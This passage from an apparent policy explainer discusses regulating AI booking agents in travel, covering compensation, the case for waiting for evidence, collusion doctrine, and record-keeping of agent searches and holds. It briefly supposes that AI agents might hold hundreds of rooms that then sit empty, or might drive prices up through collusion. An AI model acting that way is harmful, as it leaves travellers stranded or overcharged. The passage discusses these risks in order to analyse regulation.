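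At present, a traveller who slept in the terminal while 500 booked rooms stood empty probably could not get compensation. The CMA says UK consumer law requires businesses to treat customers fairly and give them clear information, but every hotel and agent involved might have done so. If powers were divided, booking platforms might set the rules for holding rooms, an independent investigator could demand records from all of them, and a separate body could order compensation. That body would still have to decide who pays when nobody was at fault, which is difficult under any such scheme.

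### The case for waiting

Regulators have good reasons to wait for evidence of harm. AI agents still make well under 1% of bookings at one of the largest travel companies, and nobody has yet traced a fare surge to them. Rules based on today's models could soon be out of date, as the difference between the prices set by GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 suggests. Large companies could also bear registration and search charges more easily than start-ups could, so early rules could protect them from competition that agents might otherwise create.

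A column in Mint argues that the legal doctrine on collusion between AI agents may now be too broad. If so, a hotel could face penalties for prices it neither planned nor understood.

Waiting for proof also has a drawback, because proof can take years. Most of the German petrol stations that adopted pricing software seem to have done so in the summer of 2017, but the study that measured the effect on margins appeared in its final form only in 2024. If agents spread as quickly in travel, they could be handling many bookings long before anyone measures their effect.

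Keeping better records would shorten that delay without capping fares or restricting what agents do. If platforms stored searches, holds and cancellations, and marked those made by agents, investigators could check after the next airport closure how many rooms had been booked twice. The platforms would have to pay for storage and protect travellers' privacy.
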